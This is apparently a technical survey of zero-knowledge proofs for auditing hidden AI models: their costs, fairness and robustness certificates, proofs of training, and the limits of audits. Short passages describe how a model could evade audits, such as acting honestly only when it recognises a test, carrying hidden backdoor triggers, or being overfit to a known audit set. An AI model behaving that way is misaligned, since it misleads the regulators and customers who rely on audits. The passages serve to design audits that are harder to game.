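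Few individual insurance decisions will interest that many people, although a published benchmark result might. The calculation assumes that everyone who wants to check has a suitable GPU and is allowed to see the model. A customer with a laptop can't run a 32-billion-parameter model at a practical speed, so a proof may be worth producing even if only a few people check it. If the model is hidden, outsiders can't run it at all, and the proof has to be compared with other ways of establishing trust, such as giving one auditor access.

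### Proving only a sample

In an audit, the insurer can avoid most of the proving cost by committing to all its answers before the auditor chooses which ones it must prove. Suppose it uses a public model such as Qwen2.5-32B and each case takes 4,096 tokens. In the earlier example with a five-point tolerance gap, the audit set has 16,955 cases and the auditor spot-checks 182. Multiplying Solberg's figures for a single proof gives these totals:

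| | All 16,955 answers | 182 randomly chosen answers |
|---|---|---|
| Price of proving | $1,085 | $12 |
| Proving time on one GPU | 18 days | 4.7 hours |
| Size of the proofs | 2.4 TB | 26 GB |
| Checking time on one CPU core | 89 hours | 57 minutes |

Computing the 16,955 answers takes about 8.8 GPU-hours, or $22. Proofs for the sample raise the insurer's computing bill by about half, while proofs for all the answers would make it about fifty times as large. Proving in batches of four lowers the price of the proofs to about $8 for the sample and $746 for all the answers.

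For a hidden model, the insurer would need a system like FlashProve. If every case fits in 1,024 tokens, proving all 16,955 cases takes about 44 hours on one H100, and proving 182 takes 28 minutes. The commitment adds 39 minutes either way.

The sample supports only a claim about the overall error rate. A customer who wants to check that the committed model produced a particular denial needs a proof of that decision, which costs another 6.4 cents. Song tries to reduce this cost by proving only sampled blocks of a single answer. With 315 samples, a platform can skip just under half of the work undetected. Lowering that share to a tenth takes 2,073 samples and multiplies the proving cost by about 6.6.

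Song's measurements don't yet show that the method saves time. A proof with 153 samples took 450 seconds of GPU time for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, whereas Sable proves the whole computation of a model about fifty times larger in 92.5 seconds. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Song's design, which also hides the weights and works with the floating-point model the platform already runs.

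### Who pays

Only the platform has access to a hidden model, so it has to produce the proofs, and each auditor pays for its own checking. A platform may also have its own reasons to invest in a prover. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a workshop report from the research organisation FAR.AI, points out that provable inference would also help developers detect insiders who tamper with a deployed model. A company that has already set up the system for its own security would pay little more for an audit than the cost of proving each answer.

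Anyone can check a non-interactive proof, so auditors can share the results. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) packages proofs over a whole dataset into a single attestation that accompanies the model's evaluation results. If twenty auditors split the $1,085 for a complete set of proofs, each would pay about $54.

Sampling can be cheaper still if the auditors share one sample. If all twenty draw their own, each needs about 300 proofs to keep the chance that any of them misses a lie below 1%, and the insurer has to produce up to 6,000 proofs, for $384. With a shared sample, chosen by a lottery draw after the insurer has committed to its answers, the whole group needs only 182 proofs, for $12, although an unlucky draw would mislead all of them at once. The auditors can't use a hash of the insurer's answers to choose the sample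 instead, because the insurer could keep changing the answers until the sample missed the false ones.

An auditor who may demand any number of proofs can greatly raise the platform's costs while spending little, so the two sides would need to agree on a sample size or a fee beforehand. At these prices, computing is unlikely to be the main expense in audits that depend on human judgement. The proofs cost $12, while the platform would also have to pay for roughly 1,400 hours of expert work.

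## Which properties of a hidden model have been proved?

A proof that the insurer's model produced a given answer doesn't show that the model is fair. To prove fairness, the parties must first define it as a calculation, because these systems can prove only that a calculation gives a certain result. A proof removes only the doubt about whether an automated decision came from the stated program, which Allen and colleagues separate from the doubt about whether the program does what people wanted.

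Researchers have tried two ways to prove fairness between groups. A dataset-based proof runs the model on an audit set and computes each group's approval rate inside the proof. A weight-based proof derives an upper limit on the gap between the groups from the hidden weights and a few public facts about the population, without running the model.

### Proving a statistic on an audit set

South and colleagues described the dataset-based approach in general terms, and *ZK-SR117* (Uddin, Orpita and colleagues, 2026) applied it to US mortgage lending. The design is named after SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's guidance on how banks should manage the risks of their models.

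The model is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Its four features are income, loan amount, the ratio of debt to income and the ratio of the loan to the property's value. The audit set contains 32,768 mortgage applications from 2022, divided into 32 chunks of 1,024. For each chunk, the prover runs the model on every application and outputs four counts for white and nonwhite applicants. Anyone can then add the counts across chunks and calculate the gap in approval rates.

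Each of the 32 proofs took less than 4 seconds to produce. The resulting gap was 6.24 percentage points, within 0.29 points of the gap on all 102,477 applications that the researchers kept out of training. They attribute the difference to sampling. The proofs therefore certify that the model exceeds the five-point limit the researchers use as an illustration.

The chunks solve a problem with large sums. When Uddin and colleagues added up all the records in one step, the total exceeded the range that their proving software, EZKL, had prepared for it. At 8,192 records the result was off by 98%. Adding the records in pairs avoided the overflow, but EZKL couldn't set up the proof within several minutes even for 1,024 records.

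One record had a loan-to-value ratio about 2,900 standard deviations from the average, probably a placeholder code, which stopped one chunk's proof from finishing. The researchers then published a rule that clips extreme values and applied it to all the data. This also changed the fitted model, and the gap on the held-out applications fell from 9.1 points to 6.5. That 2.6-point change is about nine times the 0.29-point difference between the proved gap and the held-out one, so an auditor who checks the proofs but not the cleaning rule misses the larger source of error.

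The same design works for calibration, meaning whether a model's stated probabilities match how often it is right. The prover sorts cases into ten bins by predicted probability and outputs three totals per bin. These proofs took about 14.7 seconds each, and the calibration error they gave differed by 0.0004 from a direct calculation on the same records. The design works for any measure that adds up across chunks, but not for measures that rank all the cases against one another, such as the chance that the model scores a random good borrower above a random bad one.

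Much of the protocol exists only on paper:

| | Built and tested | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Properties | Approval gap, calibration error | Ranking accuracy, stress tests, drift over time and others |
| Choosing the records | Sampling from a fixed, published seed | A seed from a public random beacon, and a proof that the bank sampled correctly |
| The pool of records | A local file | A commitment to the pool before anyone knows the seed |
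| The model | Weights built into the proving program | A separate commitment to the weights |

The parts that are only proposed are mainly those that would stop a dishonest bank. A bank could predict the audit set if the seed is fixed, and it could remove applications that might count against it beforehand if it hasn't committed to the pool. The researchers confirmed that a proof from one version of the model fails against the checking key of a retrained version. A bank therefore can't reuse an old certificate for a new model if the examiner has the right key, but the examiner has no independent commitment to compare that key with.

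Even with all these parts in place, an audit can miss a real gap if the sample is too small. Uddin and colleagues simulated an examiner who flags a model only when the measured gap exceeds five points by more than chance would explain. The examiner caught a true gap of seven points 89% of the time with 32,768 records, of which 19% concerned the smaller group, but only 13% of the time with 1,024 records.

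### Deriving a limit from the weights

In *FAIRZK*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to avoid proving every decision on a large audit set, which was very slow at the time. For each feature, their system, FairZK, needs the difference δ between the two groups' averages and the largest distance Δ between any person's value and the average of that person's group. Census statistics might supply both. If not, someone who holds a private dataset can calculate them and prove the result.

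For a logistic regression with weights *w*, the limit is

gap ≤ ¼ · |Σ wᵢδᵢ| + ½ · Σ |wᵢ|Δᵢ

Suppose the insurer's model has two features with weights 2 and 1. The groups' averages differ by 0.1 on the first feature and 0.04 on the second, and nobody is more than 0.5 from their group's average on the first or 0.6 on the second. The first term, ¼ · 0.24 = 0.06, reflects the difference between the groups, and ¼ is the steepest slope of the curve that converts totals into scores. The second term, ½ · (1 + 0.6) = 0.8, allows for the worst case in how people are spread around their group's average. The insurer can therefore prove that the gap is at most 86 points, although the gap estimated from the averages alone is nearer 6.

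For a neural network, the platform repeats a similar calculation at every layer. It needs the spectral norm of each weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Calculating this norm inside a proof would be slow, so the platform calculates it outside and proves only that the result is correct. The norm is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of the matrix multiplied by its own transpose. The platform commits to all the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of this product and proves that together they reproduce it, apart from small rounding errors. It also proves that the eigenvectors are nearly at right angles to one another. Without this second check, a dishonest platform could list a small eigenvalue several times and leave out the largest.

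FairZK proved such a limit for a network with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds on one core of a laptop processor. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that OATH, a system that proves a sample of decisions already served, would take 115 days for a network of similar size.

The proved limits are extremely loose. A gap between two rates can't exceed 1, or 100 percentage points, so a certificate with a limit above 1 doesn't rule out any possible gap. Zhang and colleagues compared the limit with the real gap for 18 models, and all 18 limits were above 1. A three-layer network trained on income data had a real gap of 0.138 and a proved limit of 98. For a two-layer network trained on German credit data, the figures were 0.087 and 2,022.

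Zhang and colleagues therefore propose using the limit as a score for comparing models of the same design. Within each set of three models they tested, the fairer models had lower scores, though not in proportion to their gaps. Between two of the income networks, the real gap fell from 9.5 points to 0.7, while the score fell only from 57.0 to 54.8. Scores for different designs aren't comparable without further adjustment. A German credit network with a gap of 1.4 points scored 301, while a network for predicting reoffending with a gap of 24.9 points scored 173.

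Another weakness of the formula is that it limits the gap between the groups' average scores, not the gap between their approval rates. Zhang and colleagues treat the two as the same, but they can differ if the insurer approves everyone who scores above 0.5. If all men score 0.51 and all women score 0.49, the average scores differ by only 0.02, but the insurer approves every man and no woman.

A dishonest insurer could exploit this by dividing all its weights, and any constant in the formula, by 100. Every score would move closer to one half without crossing it, so every decision would stay the same, but the proved limit in the example above would fall from 0.86 to 0.0086. A low FairZK score therefore gives no assurance about approval rates when a platform decides by such a cut-off.

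### A guarantee for one applicant

A customer denied by an insurer may care less about group averages than about whether the insurer would have treated a similar person differently. *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) proves fairness for one decision at a time. Its definition, local individual fairness, separates sensitive features, such as sex, from the rest. The certificate for each decision gives a distance ε and guarantees that the model makes the same decision for everyone whose other features are within ε of the customer's, whatever their sensitive features.

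To find ε, the platform uses the geometry of networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into regions with flat sides and applies a single linear formula in each region. The search starts in the customer's region and crosses sides in order of distance, nearest first, until it reaches one where the decision changes. The platform repeats the search for every possible value of the sensitive features and reports the smallest distance. To reduce computation, the proof measures the distance to the whole plane in which each side lies, so the reported ε, and therefore the model's certified fairness, may be too low but never too high.

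The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of units, and the platform has to prepare for all of them in advance. The largest network in the tests had two hidden layers with 8 and 2 units. The proof also reveals a little about the model, because it shows how many sides the search examined.

A large ε doesn't rule out discrimination through other features. If the model denies anyone who has worked part-time, and most of those people are women, a woman who has worked part-time could still receive a large ε, because the model would also deny a man with the same history. Measuring demographic parity would expose this pattern. Luck and colleagues also note that FairProof needs no reference dataset that a platform could manipulate, but it can't guarantee anything about fairness before the model is in use.

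### Robustness to small changes

If the sensitive features are held fixed, FairProof's question becomes how much an input can change before the decision changes, which is a question about robustness. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) uses a system called PANDA to prove robustness for much larger networks. The auditor and the platform agree on an input and how much each of its numbers may change. The platform then proves that no combination of changes within these limits alters the model's classification.

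PANDA avoids the search through regions by using an existing method called CROWN, which encloses each unit's output between two straight lines. Suppose a ReLU unit's input *z* can lie anywhere between −2 and 3. Its output then lies between zero and the line 0.6*z* + 1.2, which meets the true output at both ends of the range. Combining such lines through all the layers gives a limit on how far the final result can move. If the original class stays ahead even in the worst case, the classification is robust.

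A proof that covers a continuous range of inputs can't check them one by one. Zhong and colleagues instead test whether a straight line stays on the correct side of an S-shaped curve by checking at most four points. These are the two ends of the range and the places, at most two, where the line and the curve have the same slope. The distance between the line and the curve can be smallest only at these points, so a line that is on the correct side at all of them is on the correct side everywhere in the range. The platform chooses the lines outside the proof, where a search takes little time, and proves only that they pass this test.

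The largest network has 2.9 million parameters and recognises handwritten digits. CROWN alone takes about half a second to certify one image on this network, while PANDA takes four to six minutes. On the small FairProof network that both systems could handle, PANDA took about half as long as FairProof to produce a proof, but FairProof's proofs were smaller and faster to check.

The measured version of PANDA left out the masking that hides the weights, so its timings are not yet those of a zero-knowledge system. Zhong and colleagues expect the masking to raise the proving time by a small constant factor. The proofs also apply to a version of the network that uses whole-number arithmetic. Nobody has proved that PANDA's rounding preserves the guarantee for the original network, though in the tests PANDA confirmed every claim that CROWN had certified. According to Zhong and colleagues, a rival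 system, Azkaban, accounts for rounding rigorously but is slower and has much larger proofs.

CROWN can also fail to certify a robust decision because its linear bounds are too loose, so a missing certificate is not evidence of a fault. Each certificate covers only one image, so a claim about the model's typical robustness would need many such proofs on a random sample of images.

### Proving that an explanation is genuine

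Many customers want a reason for a decision, and the company has a motive to give one they can't contest. It might compute the explanation from a different model, or rerun a random procedure until it produces a harmless-looking reason. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for proving that an explanation came from the committed model by a stated procedure.

The procedure is LIME, a widely used method for explaining single decisions. It creates a few hundred artificial applicants similar to the real one, runs the model on each, and fits a simple weighted formula to its decisions. The features with the largest weights become the explanation. In ExpProof, the random choice of artificial applicants depends on a secret number the company committed to in advance and another number the customer supplies, so neither side can control the choice.

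Fitting the formula requires an optimisation, which would be slow to run inside a proof. The company instead supplies its solution and evidence that no solution could have an error below a certain value. If the solution's error is close to that value, the solution must be close to the best possible, and the proof only has to compare two numbers.

Yadav, Laufer and colleagues tested ExpProof on networks with two layers of 16 units and on forests of five or six decision trees. If an applicant is far from the line between approval and denial, all the artificial applicants may receive the same decision, which leaves nothing to explain. To avoid this, a variant first moves to the nearest point with the opposite outcome, but this raised the average proving time from 1.2 to 4.9 minutes.

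ExpProof can't detect a model that the company trained to give harmless explanations for biased decisions. The explanation would be misleading even though the agreed procedure produced it correctly. Preventing this would require evidence about how the company trained the model, such as the existing proofs of fair training for decision trees.

### How the two approaches compare

The published costs come from different machines and proof systems, so they show only rough orders of magnitude:

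| System | Statement proved | Largest model | Proving time | Checking time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZK-SR117 | Group counts on 32,768 records | Logistic regression, 4 features | About 2 minutes in total | Under 2 s | 25 MB |
| FairZK | Limit on the gap in average scores | 47 million parameters | 343 s | 16 s | 1,175 MB |
| FairProof | Same decision for all similar people | Hidden layers of 8 and 2 units | About 70 s per decision (German credit data) | Seconds | 44 KB |
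| PANDA | Same class after any small change | 2.9 million parameters | 226 to 334 s per input | 10 to 14 s | 17 to 32 MB |
| ExpProof | Explanation follows from the model | Two layers of 16 units | Up to 90 s per decision | 0.12 s | 13 KB |

For a dataset-based proof, the auditor must supply fresh records showing each person's group and, for some measures, the correct outcome. FairZK needs only averages and ranges for the two groups. These are easier to obtain and expose no individual records, but the ranges must hold for everyone the certificate will cover.

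Both approaches reveal the model's architecture and publish a result. The auditor needs only the final gap, but ZK-SR117 discloses 128 counts across its 32 chunks. Uddin and colleagues calculate that publishing only a pass or fail would leak at most one bit per audit, but the version they built discloses the counts. A further proof that adds up the counts and compares the gap with the limit would keep them hidden.

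The work in a dataset-based proof grows with the size of the model multiplied by the number of records, while FairZK's work depends on the model alone. FairZK's speed advantage is therefore greatest with large audit sets. On a credit dataset with 1,000 records, it was only three times as fast as proving every decision of a two-layer network. For logistic regression, FairZK is slower than the dataset-based approach if the platform also has to prove the group averages and ranges from a private dataset.

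Proofs on a dataset can cover any definition of fairness that the auditor can calculate from decisions, groups and outcomes, including demographic parity, equal opportunity and calibration. FairZK covers parity between average scores, and can cover equal opportunity if the averages and ranges describe only people who deserve approval. It can't cover calibration, which depends on how predictions match individual outcomes. Neither approach covers individual fairness, but FairProof does, by examining the weights around one person's data.

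For an auditor today, the dataset-based approach is clearly better for group fairness. It gives a gap of 6.24 points with a known sampling error, while FairZK gives a limit of 98 on a quantity that can't exceed 1. The main argument for weight-based proofs was that proving many decisions took a lot of computation, but systems such as FlashProve have since reduced this sharply. A much tighter limit would again give auditors a reason to use weight-based proofs, since it would apply to a whole population without sampling, but Zhang and colleagues describe finding one as an open problem.

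### What remains unproved for language models

No weight-based proof of fairness or robustness has covered a network close to the size of a modern language model. FairZK's largest network is thousands of times smaller than Llama 4 Maverick, and PANDA's is smaller still. Both systems handle only plain layered networks, without the attention steps that language models use. Even if a prover could handle a model that large, the limits loosen with every layer and would probably be useless after dozens of layers.

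Proofs on an audit set extend to language models. A platform can prove each of its answers with a system such as FlashProve, and an auditor who is allowed to see the answers can count the bad ones without further proof. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) hides the answers too. The auditor first chooses a scoring formula, and the platform then commits to its model. After that, the auditor chooses the texts, and the platform proves the model's score on them.

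The basic score is the loss, which measures how low a probability the model assigns to each next token of a text. Liang and colleagues build other audits from it. They measure fairness by the difference in loss between texts about two groups, and they use the loss on a set of refusals as a safety check. An unusually low loss on a private document suggests that the model memorised it. Proving took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, on texts of 512 tokens. These timings cover only the operations that were benchmarked individually, so a complete certificate would take longer.

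The loss is also an indirect measure of behaviour. A model can assign a fairly high probability to a written refusal and still comply when a user rephrases the request. To prove a rate of harmful answers, the platform would need a proof that covers both generating the answers and scoring them with a fixed program, usually another model. The certificate would then cover that program's scores, including its mistakes. If people judge the answers instead, the proof does not cover their judgement.

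For large language models, several of the claims that matter most to the public have no proof of either kind: that the model will never give instructions for a weapon, that it contains no hidden trigger for harmful behaviour, and that it doesn't deceive its users. The first claim is easy to state once a program defines "instructions for a weapon", but it covers every possible prompt. With a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens, there are about 10^518 prompts of 100 tokens, so testing them all is impossible, and no known method can use the weights to derive a useful limit on what the model will output.

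Proving that a model is not deceptive poses a more basic problem, because there is no agreed way to calculate from a model's weights and answers whether it is deceiving anyone. A platform can prove that its model passed a particular honesty test, but a model that behaves honestly only when it recognises a test would pass too.

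## Can a platform prove how its model was trained?

A full description of a finished model may not show how the platform trained it. Suppose a novelist suspects that a company trained its chatbot on her books. The chatbot might quote a passage that the company took from a review, or never quote her even though the company used every chapter. A regulator may also want to know whether an insurer applied a fairness rule during training, or added random noise to protect the customers whose records it used.

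The noise question shows most clearly why testing the model isn't enough. The noise is meant to achieve differential privacy, which limits how much one person's record can affect the outcome of training:

Pr( M(D) ∈ S ) ≤ e^ε · Pr( M(D′) ∈ S )

Here D and D′ are datasets that differ in one person's record, M is the training procedure, S is any set of possible models, and ε is the privacy limit. With an ε of 0.1, one record can raise the probability of any outcome by at most about 10.5%, though many practical versions allow a small exception. The definition compares all the models the procedure might have produced, but the auditor sees only one of them. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) shows that black-box tests can't verify such a guarantee, because a training program can contain a backdoor that outputs the training data only when someone activates it.

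### ZkAudit: a proof for every training step

Training changes a model's weights in many small steps. Suppose a model has a single weight *w*, currently 3, and predicts *w* times its input. For an example with input 2 and correct output 10, it predicts 6. This calculation is the forward pass. The backward pass then finds the gradient, the rate at which the error changes with the weight. For half the squared error, the gradient is (6 − 10) · 2 = −8. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new weight is 3 − 0.1 · (−8) = 3.8.

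In *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024) proposed ZkAudit, a protocol for proving this calculation for every step of a training run.

1. The platform publishes a commitment to each training example.
2. A public source of random bits determines the order in which training uses the examples, so the platform can't choose an order that steers the result.
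3. The platform trains the model, starting from random weights or a public pre-trained model. For each batch of examples, it proves that the forward pass, backward pass and update turned the old weights into the new ones.
4. It publishes these proofs and a commitment to the final weights.
5. An auditor sends an audit function, which can be any calculation on the training data and the weights. The platform publishes the result, with a proof that it used the committed data and weights.

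Each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so the platform can't train on an undeclared example between two steps. If the novelist's books aren't in the committed data, they didn't influence the training. But if the platform started from a public pre-trained model, the proof doesn't cover the data used to train that model.

Like the inference provers, ZkAudit replaces floating-point arithmetic with multiples of a fixed unit, but training needs a smaller unit because the weight updates are tiny. If a step should change a weight by 0.0002 and the unit is 1/4,096, the change is about 0.82 of a unit. Rounding down leaves the weight unchanged, and rounding to the nearest unit makes the change 22% too large. With a unit of 1/32,768, the error from rounding to the nearest unit falls to 7%.

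The smaller unit makes proving much slower. For MobileNet v2, an image classifier with about 3.5 million parameters, proving one step on one image took 48 seconds with the larger unit and 328 seconds with the smaller one. Checking the proof took 10 milliseconds in both cases. At 328 seconds per image, proving a single pass through the smallest of the image datasets, 1,020 photographs of flowers, would take about 93 hours.

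Waiwitlikhit and colleagues therefore carried out the training in full but only estimated the cost of proving it. On three image datasets, their fixed-point models came within 0.7 percentage points of the accuracy of ordinary training. The cheapest run that stayed within 1% of ordinary accuracy would have cost $282 to prove. They also trained a small recommender system on 900,188 film ratings, and priced several example audits:

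| Audit | What the function calculates | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Censorship | An item's rank among randomly sampled items | $0.42 to within 5 percentage points, $10.59 to within 1 |
| Copyright | Whether any of the 1,020 flower images resembles a rightsholder's image | $108 |
| Demographic disparity | Summary statistics on the groups in the training data | $108 |
| Counterfactual | How recommendations change after a change to the training | $8,456, including proofs of two training runs |

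The copyright audit compares features extracted from the images, so its accuracy is limited by how well those features capture similarity. ZkAudit also reveals the model's architecture and does not protect against deliberately corrupted training data.

### Fairness rules, privacy noise and longer runs

Confidential-PROFITT (2023) lets a platform prove fairness to a regulator for decision trees, which reach a decision through a series of yes-or-no questions. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *zkLoRA* that the method can prove within minutes that training produced a tree that satisfies demographic parity constraints, without revealing the tree or anyone's sensitive attributes.

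Confidential-DPproof (2024) lets a platform prove to an auditor that it trained its model with DP-SGD, a standard method for differential privacy. At each step, DP-SGD limits how far any one record can move the weights, then adds noise. If the limit is 1 and a customer's record would move the weights by 5, DP-SGD scales that movement down to 1, so that a known amount of noise can hide it. Liang and colleagues cite a time of about 100 hours for a logistic regression with 41,000 parameters. The auditor has to stay online throughout, and the process doesn't produce a certificate that others can check. Luck and colleagues add that such a proof can guarantee little because the platform chooses the training data.

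A later system, VeriDP (2026), also proves the clipping and the noise step by step. Xia and colleagues report proving times of 0.34 to 8.5 seconds per training example on one processor core, for models with up to 11.2 million parameters.

Kaizen (2024) proves the full training of deep networks and combines the proofs of successive steps, so the auditor doesn't have to check thousands of them. For VGG-11, an image-recognition network with about 10 million parameters, Liang and colleagues cite 15 minutes of proving per step, a 1.6 MB proof and 0.13 seconds to check it.

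### Fine-tuning a language model

Many companies adapt an existing language model to their own data instead of training one from scratch. A common method, LoRA, leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has 16.8 million weights, the addition can consist of two thin matrices with 65,536 numbers in total.

Liao and colleagues built a prover for this kind of training, now called VeriLoRA, which covers the forward pass, the backward pass and the update. The prover still has to work through the whole model, because both passes go through the fixed weights. Proving one step on one example took from 122 seconds for a model with 3 billion parameters to 249 seconds for one with 13 billion. Computing the commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds. Checking the proof took less than four seconds.

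The proof therefore takes about a thousand times as long as the training step, according to Xia and colleagues, one of whom also co-wrote the VeriLoRA paper. When they ran the system on a 7-billion-parameter model, they measured ratios of 5,000 for a text of 64 tokens and 11,100 for one of 2,048. The shorter text took 38 seconds to prove, well below the published range of 122 to 249 seconds, and the longer one took 253 seconds, just above it. The ratios are higher because the ordinary step used for comparison was so short, taking only about 8 to 23 milliseconds by these figures.

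If the insurer fine-tunes the 3-billion-parameter model on 8,000 past claims, one claim per step, the proofs will take about 11 days on one GPU, at 122 seconds each. The commitments could take up to 14 more days, although the insurer could save some of that time by reusing its commitments to the fixed weights. More GPUs would shorten the wait but not reduce the total work. Xia and colleagues list another system, VFT, as taking 17 to 31 seconds per step and producing a single certificate for the whole run, but its developers did not report the model's size.

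### Proving the result instead of the training

Liang and colleagues avoid this cost by leaving the training steps out of the proof. The "PoT" in zkLLMPoT stands for "proof of training", but the statement it proves is

v = L( f(S) )

where *f* is the committed model, *S* is the set of texts that the auditor chose after the commitment, *L* is the agreed scoring formula and *v* is the score. The training data and the training steps don't appear. The proof therefore takes the same time whether the platform trained the model for a thousand steps or a million.

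Such a certificate can show that fine-tuning had an intended effect. In published experiments that Liang and colleagues cite, adapting a model to biomedical text lowered its loss on such text from 1.32 to 0.99, so it gave the correct next token about 39% more probability on average. The same training raised the loss on the original kind of text from 1.19 to 1.63. A platform could commit to the model before and after fine-tuning and prove changes like these on fresh texts.

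But the statement no longer describes how the platform achieved the score. Suppose the insurer trains one model with the promised privacy noise and another without it. If both reach a loss of 1.2 on the auditor's texts, both can receive the same certificate. The novelist gets only indirect evidence, because an ordinary loss on her book doesn't show that the company left it out of the training data. Liang and colleagues caution against reading the certificate as a guarantee of a model's provenance.

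zkLLMPoT compares its time of 41 to 59 seconds for models with more than a billion parameters with Kaizen's 15 minutes per step for a much smaller one. The comparison is a poor measure of efficiency, because only Kaizen proves that the platform carried out the training. The zkLLMPoT benchmarks also used artificial numbers instead of a real model's weights.

### Recording the whole run and checking samples

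A platform can also commit to every training step as it happens and later prove only the steps that an auditor picks. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) developed a version without a zero-knowledge proof of each step. A program on the trainer's machines records fingerprints of the data and of the weights before and after each update, links the records into a signed chain, and replays random steps to check them. Anyone can then ask whether a particular item was in the training data.

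Training a language model with 2 billion parameters took at most 1.19 times as long as usual with this method. To keep the slowdown this small, the practical version runs the checking program in scrambled form on the trainer's own machines. This relies on the strong assumption that the trainer can't forge the program's behaviour or extract its code, and the guarantee fails if the trainer does either. The verifier also needs the final weights, so the method doesn't yet suit a company that keeps its model secret.

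Xia and colleagues describe a similar system for fine-tuning that uses trusted hardware to rerun the sampled parts. It slowed training by 11 to 36%, and for a 14-billion-parameter model it stored 179 to 304 GB per 2,048 examples. They consider replacing the trusted hardware with zero-knowledge proofs an open problem.

### A proposal for frontier training runs

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes a way to prove how a model was trained, even for the largest training runs. The first thing the method is meant to prove is how much computation a run used. The EU AI Act applies stricter rules to general-purpose models trained with more than about 10^25 operations, but regulators have to rely on developers' own figures. An international agreement would face the same problem.

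The design requires the developer to commit to the initial weights, the dataset and a confidential description of the procedure before training starts. The GPUs must perform every operation in a fixed order so that a rerun gives exactly the same bits. During the run, they compute fingerprints of six sets of intermediate values in each layer at every step. A separate device, ideally one the auditor owns, fingerprints the traffic between machines. Without this independent record, the developer could submit consistent records of an invented run while the GPUs do something else.

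The auditor then challenges the developer on particular steps. For each one, the developer loads the stored weights, repeats the step and proves that randomly chosen results match both the fingerprints and the declared procedure. The proof covers the floating-point arithmetic that the GPUs performed, including the rounding. It splits each number into its sign, exponent and significant digits, all whole numbers, and uses about 90 equations to check each multiplication and addition. Song also keeps floating-point arithmetic but accepts any answer within a tolerance.

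Freivalds' check would save most of this work, but it adds up the numbers in a different order, so rounding can make it reject an honestly computed result. The proposal is therefore to check 4,605 random entries of each matrix product. If at least 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing them all is about one in 10^20. Checking every entry would take roughly a hundred thousand times as much work.

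The protocol has three kinds of proof. The first covers a complete step at the start of training, on examples that the auditor picks at random from the committed dataset. The second covers steps that the auditor challenges later. The third enforces limits that the developer declared in advance, by adding each step's operations to a running total and proving that the total is still below the limit.

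Sampling works well for checking such totals. If a developer secretly trains on twice the declared amount of data, half the steps use undeclared examples, and seven random checks have a 99% chance of finding one. But sampling is unlikely to detect pages from the novelist's book if they replace the data in only one of 100,000 steps. An auditor who checks 1,000 random steps has a 1% chance of checking that one.

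Nobody has built the whole system, and most of its published costs are calculations:

| Quantity | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown from fixed-order training, 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100 GPUs | 1.6% for texts of 2,048 tokens, 8.2% for 8,192 | Measured |
| Bandwidth lost when GPUs within one machine add up large results in a fixed order | 64 to 89% | Measured |
| Slowdown from computing fingerprints | 0.5 to 1.5% | Estimated |
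| Proof of one full step, 405-billion-parameter model | 7 hours on 1,024 GPUs, about $14,000 | Estimated |
| All challenges in a run of 100,000 steps | About $326,000 | Estimated |
| Total burden on training with a $100 million budget | 2 to 10% | Estimated, partly from the 7-billion-parameter test |
| Time until a deployable proof of concept | About 36 months | Estimated |

The total leaves out the bandwidth loss in the second row, which affects a common way of splitting a large model across GPUs. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect custom software could avoid most of this loss. They also assume that each GPU can prove a million equations per second, which they acknowledge may be optimistic.

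The design doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or training spread over several data centres, all of which are increasingly important at the frontier. Hardware faults would also cause roughly 100 to 1,000 silent errors in a run of this size, and an auditor can't tell a single such error from deliberate tampering.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list thirteen open problems and consider the backward pass the riskiest. Kaizen and VeriLoRA have proved backward passes only in simplified arithmetic. Nobody has proved one in a GPU's own floating-point arithmetic for a language model with even a million parameters. If that is infeasible, the protocol will need a new design.

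## Does a passed audit say anything about data the auditor did not test?

A passed audit is evidence about untested data only if the platform committed to its model before it could know which data the auditor would use. The proof itself covers only the audit set, but customers and regulators want to know about the whole population of cases.

Luck and colleagues define the difference formally. An ordinary proof establishes that f(h, S) = 1, where h is the model, S is the audit set and f is the test, such as "at most 7% wrong". The auditor would like to know whether h would also pass on a new set from the same population:

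Pr( f(h, S_new) = 1 ) > p

for some agreed probability p. The soundness of the proof system protects only the statement about S.

In one test, a model passed with a valid proof of over 99% accuracy on an audit set the platform knew in advance, yet was less than 30% accurate on fresh data from the same population. A further proof that the platform had trained the model correctly would not have exposed the problem, and two standard statistical tests comparing the training data with the audit data did not expose it either. Keeping most of the audit set secret may not prevent the problem, because in some experiments knowing a small part of the set was enough to cause it. The evidence is strongest for decision trees, for which there is also a mathematical proof. The evidence for neural networks is preliminary. On US employment data, the networks tested averaged 89% accuracy on the audit set and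 70% on other data.

The same gap can arise even when the developer doesn't intend to deceive anyone. Couteau and colleagues note that a developer who knows an evaluation dataset can overfit the model to it, fitting those examples at the expense of others. A proof of a score on a public benchmark therefore shows little about how the model will do on other data.

### What the auditor wants, tests and can guarantee

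The remedy is the commit-sample-prove order, in which the platform commits to its model before the auditor draws *n* independent records from the population. Because a sample never matches its population exactly, Luck and colleagues use three separate conditions. F is the condition the auditor wants, f is the condition the proof tests, and F̃ is the condition a pass guarantees.

| | Accuracy (share of wrong decisions) | Demographic parity (gap in approval rates) |
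|---|---|---|
| Wanted, F | At most *t* in the population | At most *t* in the population |
| Tested, f | At most *t* + δ in the audit set | At most *t* + 2δ in the audit set |
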